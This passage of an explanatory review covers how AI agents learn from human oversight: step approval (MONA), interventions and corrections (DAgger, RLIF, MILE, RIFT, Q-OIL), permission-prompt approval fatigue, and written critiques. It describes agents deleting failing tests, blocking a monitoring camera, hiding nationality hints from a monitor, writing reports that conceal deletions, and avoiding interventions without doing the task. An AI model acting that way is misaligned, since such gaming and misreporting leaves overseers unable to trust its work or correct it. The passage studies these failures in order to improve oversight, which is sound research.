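The simulated outcome can help even if it is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't change it. A false claim about a television's resolution might persuade the customer to buy it, but it doesn't alter the television in the simulation. This protection is weaker for an agent whose actions affect the evidence. If a coding agent deletes the only test for a bug, a developer who waits a week may still see nothing wrong. Delayed verdicts also bring back outcome bias, as in the database clean-up example.

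### Approving steps before the result is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go in the opposite direction. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has an overseer judge each action by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing its actual consequences. Training then increases the immediate reward for that action alone:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

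MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of the action

Ordinary training can still teach unwanted plans when people label every step, because a later reward can outweigh an earlier penalty. Suppose a developer gives −1 for deleting a failing test and 0 for leaving it alone. The agent later gets an average reward of 5 for passing tests if it deleted the failing one, and 3 if it didn't. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the label, so deleting the test scores 4, leaving it alone scores 3, and the agent learns to delete it. MONA uses only the label for that step, −1 or 0, so the agent learns to leave the test alone.

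Uesato and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction may learn to influence them so that they become easier to satisfy. If each action is instead rewarded only according to the user's judgment of that action, the assistant gets no reward for any later change in the user's preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments, using the same rewards for both.

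| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then write code to pass them | Very simple tests and poor code | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hints about nationality in the summary | Decisions that ignored nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

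In the coding task, the agent wrote tests and earned reward when its code passed them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The agent with ordinary training scored higher on its own tests and lower on separate, thorough ones. The researchers had told the agent that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model without that prompt would do this.

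In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided the penalty by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

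The agent probably tended not to mention nationality even before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still used hints.

Another loan experiment showed why the overseer shouldn't see the result. The researchers had a fixed model read each summary and make a decision, then used that decision's success as the approval. The agent learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. The shopping study avoided this because the chatbot couldn't change the facts about the product, whereas the loan agent wrote the text that the outcome depended on.

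### What foresight costs

A MONA agent can learn only what its overseer recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a brilliant move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. A coding agent could lose good ideas in the same way, for instance if its reviewer saw no reason to read an obscure configuration file that held the cause of a bug.

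The agent can still do better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of. The overseer can also ask the agent to explain an action, consult experts or spend much longer judging the action than the agent spent choosing it. But an explanation gives the agent another chance to be persuasive, and the study by Wen and colleagues shows how effectively a model can persuade reviewers.

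MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within one step. In the coding experiment, an agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Designers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera experiment, planning further ahead improved performance up to a point, beyond which the agent began to block the camera. With a less reliable overseer, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some settings produced good behaviour even with a lot of noise.

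In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They acknowledged that customer feedback after the fact can help with flattery, which takes only one step, but they expected foresight combined with better ways of judging single steps to be safer for very capable systems. This approach depends mostly on the overseer's judgment. If a developer believes that the failing test is obsolete and approves its deletion, the agent will learn to delete it under MONA.

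## What do corrections and interventions reveal that a later verdict does not?

An overseer who watches an agent and steps in only when something seems wrong does much less work than one who approves every action. This still produces evidence of when the overseer stepped in, what they did instead, and what they let pass.

Suppose the coding agent shows each command before running it. The developer lets it read the bug report and reproduce the fault, then stops it from deleting the failing test and types "keep the test and look for the cause". As in the earlier example, a run that fixes the bug is worth 6 to the developer if it keeps the test and 2 if not. In the table, Q is the expected return after an action, and c is the effort of interrupting, in the same units.

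| Evidence | Constraint on values | In the coding run |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer stepped in | Q(developer's choice) − Q(expected from the agent) > c | Letting the agent delete the test would cost more than an interruption |
| What the developer did instead | Q(correction) > Q(agent's action) | Keeping the test is better than deleting it |
| What the developer let pass | Q(developer's choice) − Q(agent's action) < c | Steps 1 and 2 were good enough not to interrupt |

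A score of 7 out of 10 at the end would rate all eight steps together, so it wouldn't show how good each one was. The interruption identifies a single step, and the typed instruction gives a better one. But the interruption also ends the original run, so nobody judges the steps that would have followed.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Corrections also change which situations a learner sees. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to fix a weakness in plain imitation. A learner that copies an expert's recorded runs sees only the situations the expert got into. If an expert developer never edits the wrong file, the recordings never show how to undo such an edit. A learner that makes this mistake has no example to follow and is likely to make another.

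If the learner departs from the expert on a fraction ε of steps in situations that the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow to about T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake didn't lead to others.

DAgger collects the missing examples in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
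3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who says whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. Apart from a constant, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows with uTε instead of T²ε. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

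If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and DAgger is a large improvement over plain imitation. If the agent has wiped a database without a backup, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. Correcting the agent's later steps can't teach it to recover, because the database can't be restored.

Labelling every situation afterwards is awkward for tasks such as driving, so a later version, HG-DAgger, lets the person take the controls and trains the policy on what they do. Copying these interventions can teach the wrong behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

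RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) learns from when the driver intervenes instead. The action just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that always leads to this penalty three steps later has a value of about −0.73, so the car can learn to slow down earlier. The method needs no task reward and doesn't assume that the driver corrects the car well, only that the driver intervenes more often when the car drives badly. In experiments with mostly simulated supervisors, Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants, with the largest advantage when the supervisor's own actions were poor.

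### What the person expected

People sometimes intervene before the agent has done anything wrong. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a supervisor who has to decide whether to intervene without seeing the robot's next action. If a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the supervisor may take over because they expect the arm to hit the jar. They are less likely to take over if the jar is plastic, because a collision would do less harm.

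For a person who has a particular action in mind, the formula is:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(person's action) − average Q of the actions they expect from the robot − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into 84%. The value of c is high if stepping in takes a lot of effort.

Suppose two developers can't see the agent's commands in advance. Both value keeping the test at 6 and deleting it at 2, and both subtract 1 for interrupting. The first thinks the agent is 50% likely to delete the test, so they expect an average value of 4 and interrupt with probability Φ(6 − 4 − 1), or 84%. The second thinks deletion is 10% likely, so they expect 5.6 and interrupt with probability Φ(6 − 5.6 − 1), or 27%. A learner that ignored these expectations would wrongly infer that the second developer cares less about tests, when that developer just trusts the agent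 more.

MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second neural network that estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person does and doesn't step in, and it also trains the policy to imitate the person's corrections. The method assumes that the person is more likely to choose actions with a higher Q, according to a fixed formula. Under that formula, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities, so the method doesn't need to know Q.

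In a test with a real robot and one supervisor, the robot had to put a block through a tightly fitting hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while methods that only imitated people improved little. MILE also did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisors followed MILE's own formula. A study with 10 participants gives better evidence that the formula describes people. MILE predicted their interventions more accurately than a neural network without the formula, and more accurately than always predicting no intervention.

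Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limits. The formula assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and it accounts only for the current situation. A person who has watched the robot struggle for a minute may judge the same situation differently from someone who has just arrived.

### Before and after 876 corrections

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines whether a robot's behaviour before an intervention contains information that the correction doesn't. In the study, 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop it at any time and show it a different path, and the analysis used 876 of these corrections.

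Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into comparisons of the kind used to train reward models. For the period after the intervention, they treated the corrected path as better than the path the robot had planned. They did this with either a single comparison between the two paths or 30 comparisons between matching points along them.

For the period before the intervention, the method compares earlier and later moments of the robot's own path. One version assumes that every moment is worse than the one before. The other, called peak-and-drop and motivated by the peak-end rule, assumes that things improved up to some moment and then got worse until the person stepped in. Nobody records when the peak occurred, so the method alternates between estimating its timing and refitting the values.

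The table shows how well each set of comparisons supported two tasks. The first was inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The error for this task measures how far the model's probabilities for each possible position were from a target distribution centred on the correct position, with 0 for a perfect match. The second was predicting the time until the person stepped in.

| Comparisons | Goal error | Forecast error |
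|---|---|---|
| After: one for the whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: 30 matching points | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: peak-and-drop | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

People's actions after stepping in best indicated their goal, while the robot's earlier behaviour best predicted when they would step in. A model that combined 30-point comparisons with steady decline did about as well on each task as whichever of the two worked better alone. It also did about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

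The first two rows come from the same corrections. Comparing the paths point by point, instead of averaging each path into one value and comparing once, reduced the goal error by almost 90%, although results for the single comparison varied widely between training runs. Averaging loses information about where the two paths differed, much as a verdict on a whole trajectory does.

Training also used the true goals, so these results don't show that corrections alone reveal what someone wants. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't test whether a robot trained on the learned values would need fewer corrections.

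Steady decline beat peak-and-drop on both tasks, but it would fit the coding run badly because it implies that the agent was worse off after reproducing the fault than after reading the bug report. Peak-and-drop could put the peak after step 2, just before the agent tries to delete the test. Comparing neighbouring moments also generally worked better than comparing every pair, which suggests that an intervention reveals more about recent changes than about the whole path before it.

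### People react to a lack of progress

RLIF assumes that interventions tend to follow bad actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action.

People took over when the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall over the preceding steps. The robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best one available, when they intervened as when they didn't. The table shows how well three rules predicted interventions in held-out data.

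| Rule for predicting an intervention | Predictions that were right | Interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people intervened | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is too small | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Lack of progress was the best predictor of interventions, but more than four out of five of its predictions were wrong. The paper says that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, it is less surprising that lack of progress was the best predictor.

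A coding agent could stall in the same way. Suppose it reads one file five times without finding anything new, and the impatient developer interrupts just as it runs the tests. RLIF would give the −1 to running the tests. Over many runs, the agent could learn that repeated reading leads to interruptions, but each late interruption makes this harder.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, measured the effect of such delays in a simulated moon landing. A program stopped the lander a fixed number of steps after it made a mistake. The table compares RLIF with their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), which also uses an earlier policy as a guide.

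| Delay in steps | Successful landings, RLIF | Successful landings, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Even with no delay, RLIF failed in more than a third of landings. One reason is that a learner can avoid interventions without doing what the supervisor wants. In another version of the task, the program stopped the lander only if it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground so that nothing could trigger a stop.

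Pronovost and colleagues frame the problem in terms of how many policies would never trigger an intervention. If a supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy qualifies, but if the supervisor stops only one particular bad action, a huge number of policies do, including many that never finish the task. For example, a coding agent whose developer blocks only test deletions could avoid being blocked by fixing bugs properly, reading files forever or doing nothing.

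Any rule for choosing among the remaining policies needs information from elsewhere. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whichever policy a rule picks, some possible task reward would make another one better. RIFT gets this information from an earlier policy, usually one trained on demonstrations, and gives each step the following reward:

−1 if the supervisor stops the agent − ω × (difference from the earlier policy)

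The weight ω is small, 0.001 in the landing experiments, so avoiding a stop matters most. Among policies that avoid stops about equally well, RIFT selects the one most like the earlier policy. The earlier policy usually tried to land, so hovering counts against the agent. In one experiment, the program even stopped manoeuvres that the expert would have made. The agent still learned to land, by coming down more slowly and circling back if the first attempt failed.

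The earlier policy has to contain task information that the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues showed this with an earlier policy trained only to avoid interventions. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved on it. Their supervisors were all programs, so the experiments show the effects of a given pattern of interventions but not which patterns people produce.

### A correction may only be good enough

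DAgger treats the expert's action as correct, but someone who takes over from a struggling robot may only be trying to get it out of trouble. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored people's actions by dividing the number of steps needed to reach the goal after the person's action by the number needed after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions during interventions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 when people demonstrated the whole task.

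In 30% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. Even the modest assumption that a correction is better than what it replaces was often wrong for single movements. The quality measure may partly explain this, because if the reference policy grasps an object from the left, a person who grasps it from the right will look inefficient even if both methods work. Participants also steered with a hand controller, so clumsy movements don't necessarily reflect poor judgment.

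A typed correction to a coding agent avoids the clumsiness but can still ask for something less than the best action. A developer who types "put the test back and skip it for now" prefers a skipped test to a deleted one. A learner that treated skipping as the ideal action would start skipping tests it should leave running.

Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions. The robot gets its main reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions like those the person took during interventions. As interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less, so the robot can adopt methods the person never showed it.

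The bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble so that a rewarded intervention follows. This is because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward also raises the value of the actions that led to it. A coding agent could likewise learn to start deleting a test so that the developer steps in. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. One counts only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first set, so the bonus can't raise the value of earlier actions.

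Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL with and without its bonus on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts with the bonus and 30% without. With the bonus, the backpack task also needed 17 takeovers during training instead of 36. Both versions had a reward for completing the task, so these results don't show what corrections can teach without a verdict on the outcome.

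### When silence means approval

MILE learns from the times when nobody steps in, on the grounds that the robot's actions must have been good enough. This is reasonable when a participant watches a robot arm throughout a short experiment. But not stepping in shows approval of an action only if the person was watching, understood what the agent was doing and could have stopped it.

Even an attentive person lets some mistakes pass because interrupting takes effort. If the developer rates the harm of deleting the test at 4 and the effort of checking and stopping the agent at 5 on the same scale, MILE's formula gives only a 16% chance of an intervention, even if the developer is certain that the deletion is coming. Silence then means only that the mistake wasn't worth the effort of stopping it.

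In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent about a tenth as often as they objected after it had finished. Some of the users who objected afterward may have noticed a problem earlier and waited, while others probably found it only when they read the result. In both cases, a learner would have been wrong to treat the earlier silence as approval.

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, but an explicit approval may not be much better evidence of the user's judgment than silence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

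Data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that the effect is large. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check,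 which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how much a learner can infer from an approval. The estimate assumes that 1% of commands are dangerous and that people approve 97% of the safe ones and block 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The table also shows the result if people block only 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did late in a session.

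| Dangerous commands blocked | Chance of danger before an answer | After an approval | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.98% | 1.7% |

An approval hardly changes the estimated chance that a command is dangerous. A rejection changes it more, but most rejected commands would still be safe, and late in a session even a rejection is weak evidence of danger. More approvals from equally tired reviewers wouldn't help much, because most would miss the same kinds of command.

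Many actions run without a person reviewing them first. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

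This kind of absence is worse for a learner than occasional lapses. Pronovost and colleagues tested a simulated supervisor that missed 99% of the moments when it should have stopped the lander, and RIFT still landed 95% of the time. That supervisor had a new chance to react at every step, so over 50 dangerous steps it would react at least once about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A developer who has switched off the prompts and gone to lunch can't react, however long the danger lasts. Deleting a test also takes only one step, so even a supervisor who was present would have just one chance to stop it.

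A learner therefore needs a record of who was watching and who stepped in. For a coding agent, this record could include whether a prompt appeared, how long it stayed open and whether the user opened the proposed change. Approval of a plan covers only what the plan mentions. If a developer approves "fix the bug and run the tests" and then lets the agent work unprompted, nobody has judged the deletion in step 3, and the learner should treat that step as unlabelled.

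## What can a written critique carry that a score cannot?

Suppose the developer gives the eight-step run 7 out of 10 and adds the comment from the earlier example: "The fix is right, but you deleted the test that caught the bug. Put it back." Another run might also get 7 because the agent fixed the bug with clumsy code. A learner that receives only the scores will treat the two runs alike, although they need different corrections.

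| Words in the comment | What a learner can take from them |
|---|---|
| "The fix is right" | Step 6 deserves credit, whatever the total score |
| "you deleted the test" | The fault is at step 3, and it concerns the tests, not the fix |
| "that caught the bug" | The deletion matters because the project lost its check for this bug |
| "Put it back" | The remedy is to restore the test and keep the fix |

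The comment also helps with the earlier credit problem, in which every run contained both the fix and the deletion and scored 2. If deleting the test has a negative value, the fix must be worth more than 2, so the comment rules out equal credit. It doesn't determine the exact values, since −1 for the deletion and +3 for the fix are as consistent with it as −4 and +6.

The same ambiguity arises outside coding. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader of fantasy and adventure books who gets bad recommendations from two systems. The first suggests finance books, and the second suggests books the reader has already finished. Both get the same low reward, but the first needs to change genre, while the second needs to stay in the genre and suggest books the reader hasn't read.

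### Learning to do without the critique

The simplest way to use a critique is to show it to the model and let it try again. But someone who asks for a bug fix wants a good first attempt, before anybody has written a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two training methods for when critiques are available during training but not afterwards.

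In their first method, self-distillation, the model learns from its own revised answers:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. A critic comments on the attempt.
3. The model reads the task, its attempt and the comment, and tries again.
4. A program or another model scores both attempts.
5. Training makes the second attempt more or less likely as a response to the original task alone, without the comment.

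If the coding agent's second attempt fixes the bug and keeps the test, this training can make it more likely to keep the test next time, even if nobody mentions tests. The size of the change depends on an advantage:

advantage of a revision = score of the revision − average score of the first attempts

GRPO would normally compare each revision with the other revisions, but that works badly when the critic is good. Suppose 95% of revisions succeed and the model makes eight. All eight will succeed 66% of the time, and then every revision's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If 25% of first attempts succeeded, the formula above still gives each successful revision an advantage of 0.75.

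The score still limits what the model can learn from the comment. Suppose the score measures only whether the remaining tests pass, and every first attempt passes by deleting the failing test. A revision that keeps the test and passes it also scores 1, so its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Training then won't carry the improvement from the revision over to the first attempt.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique from the task and its own attempt. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each word the critic wrote, while ordinary training on the scores continues. Feedback modelling helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, almost every score is 0, but each failed attempt still comes with a comment about what went wrong.

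Feedback modelling can also use comments about faults that don't affect the score. The coding agent could learn to predict "you deleted the test" even if deleting tests doesn't lower its score. It might still delete tests, though, because the extra training rewards correct predictions rather than changes in behaviour. The model can also use this ability to criticise and revise its own attempts. Song and colleagues found that this improved answers for a few rounds before the gains levelled off.

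They tested both methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well it did on its first attempt, without a critique. The "critiques as context" column is for a model that saw critiques between its two attempts and was rewarded for both, but had no added method for transferring what it learned from the critiques to its first attempt.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Critiques as context | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
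|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories, scored from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Both methods beat training on scores alone on every task. The gains were much smaller on mathematics than on the puzzles, perhaps because the training and test problems came from different collections. Showing critiques to the model was enough by itself only for Binary Matrix.

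To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks they tried, so the model had been learning from more than a second attempt and a correctness label.

However, a language model with 235 billion parameters wrote these critiques, not people, and some of the improvement may come from a much stronger model explaining how to solve the problem. A developer's one-line comment would often contain less information. The tasks also called for a single answer rather than many actions. Song and colleagues expect that real feedback would need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective, and that very long interactions might need summarising.

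### Marked errors and ticked reasons

Researchers have also tried forms of feedback that fall between a score and free text. In an older experiment, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark errors in a model's answers to factual questions. There were three types of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
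- false or unverifiable facts
- missing information

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. The first gave a reward after each part of a sentence, the second after each sentence, and the third for the whole answer. For comparison, they trained another model on the same workers' preferences between whole answers.

Overall, reviewers preferred the answers from error-marking in 30.5% of cases and those from preference training in 24.5%; the rest were ties. The difference is small, but overall preferences don't show which kinds of errors each model made. The preference-trained model made fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but it produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Error-marking did better than preference training on all three error types.

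Recording error types separately also lets a designer change priorities later. When Wu and colleagues gave relevance more weight, the answers became shorter and more relevant, but also less factual and less complete. Similarly, a developer who records deleted tests as a separate error type could raise the penalty for them without asking anyone to judge the runs again.

Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore gave up some detail and attached rewards to sentences or parts of sentences.

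Ticking reasons from a list takes less writing than a critique. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot driving around obstacles. For each of 350 pairs, a person chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The robot then trained on its usual task reward plus a small fraction of the learned reward.

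The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its runs in a blind comparison. "Smoothing" penalizes learned rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next, and requires no human input.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
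| Comparisons | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to plain comparisons helped in every column, but smoothing alone helped more. With smoothing, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. The reasons may therefore have helped partly by steadying a reward model that had little data, which a simple mathematical assumption can also do.

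These reasons also didn't identify specific steps. The model predicted them from an average over all the steps in a clip, and people gave them only for the clip they preferred. A developer who preferred the five-step run and ticked "keeps the tests" would explain that preference, but a learner would still have to find the step that removed the test in the eight-step run.

### Critiques that people wrote

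Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, paid experienced annotators to comment on the most important shortcoming, such as a missing point or a factual error, in each of a model's summaries of Reddit posts. The model then wrote five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to use the comment best. The researchers trained another model on the chosen revisions.

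Much of the information in the comments never reached the training data. A revision picked at random addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time, and the chosen revision did so 57.4% of the time. When the model revised its summary without seeing the comment, it still addressed that point 30.8% of the time.

With 5,000 examples, evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained using written comments to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model trained directly on human-written summaries. Using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than either model. Using comments for training and comparisons for picking raised the figure to 50.8%, though in a separate evaluation. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that comments and comparisons provide different information about people's preferences.

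The content of the comments mattered too. In an earlier version of the work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), 100 comments were enough to bring a model to roughly human level at summarization. The researchers wrote those comments themselves and often described what the revised summary should include. With 100 comments from paid annotators, which were more varied, the method did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries.

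Comments on code have also worked well. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used human comments to train a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the share of basic Python problems it solved at the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points. Training on programs that people had repaired helped less, even though a repaired program contains the whole solution.

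Many human comments are very short. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators wrote 5,754 comments on stories that averaged 56.5 characters each. The developer's comment about the deleted test is 76 characters long.

People who write critiques also overlook serious faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), writers produced misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when a model suggested critiques. The writers of the summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid.

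Experienced programmers also missed planted bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. The bugs were deliberately subtle, so reviewers would probably miss fewer ordinary ones.

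The models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues' critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

### Steps that nobody mentions

The developer's comment on the eight-step run doesn't mention the wrong edit, which the agent undid, or the final report, which concealed the deletion. People tend to mention what stands out or what they most want changed. A learner that treated unmentioned steps as approved would reward the misleading report.

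The results from Saunders and colleagues show that when a critique doesn't mention a flaw, that can be weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Suppose half of all summaries contain a planted flaw, readers find it 27% of the time, and they never report one that isn't there. If a reader doesn't mention such a flaw, the chance that the summary has one is still 0.73 / (0.73 + 1), or 42%. The evidence is even weaker if the instructions ask only for the most important shortcoming, because a careful reader would then leave out any lesser ones on purpose.

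Wu and colleagues trained their reward models to treat unmarked text as free of errors, which was more reasonable because they had told workers to mark every error. But workers didn't check the facts in passages they had already marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left those sentences out when they trained the reward model for facts. A learner could likewise treat uncommented steps as unlabelled.

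A comment can also be ambiguous. "You deleted the test" doesn't identify the step if the agent deleted two tests. Even if the step is clear, the general lesson may not be. The agent could conclude that it should never delete a test, never delete a failing one, or never delete one without asking. The strictest rule would be wrong for a test of a feature that no longer exists. Another sentence from the developer would settle this, but a learner working from old comments can't ask for one.

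A stated reason may not be what drove the judgment. In the medical experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, people who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good. A developer who was annoyed by a slow run might likewise complain about the test because that is easier to justify. One check is to show the developer two runs that differ only in whether the agent kept the test. If the developer has no preference, the test was probably not the real reason for the low score.

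### Turning text back into numbers

Most training methods need numbers at some point, and converting a critique into numbers can discard what made it useful. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a language model writes a critique of a summary and marks up to two phrases that improve it and up to two that harm it. If a summary has three harmful phrases, at least one goes unmarked. Song and colleagues object that this approach reduces the text to the same kind of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning. The marks still record where the faults are, but not why they are faults or how to fix them.

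*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) converts human comments into yes-or-no statements, such as "includes inline comments: no". A language model extracted about 1.2 million statements from comments on pairs of answers. The researchers removed those marked "partially", because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They then kept a statement only if everyone else who commented on the same answer made a similar point. About 100,000 statements remained, an average of 1.27 per comment.

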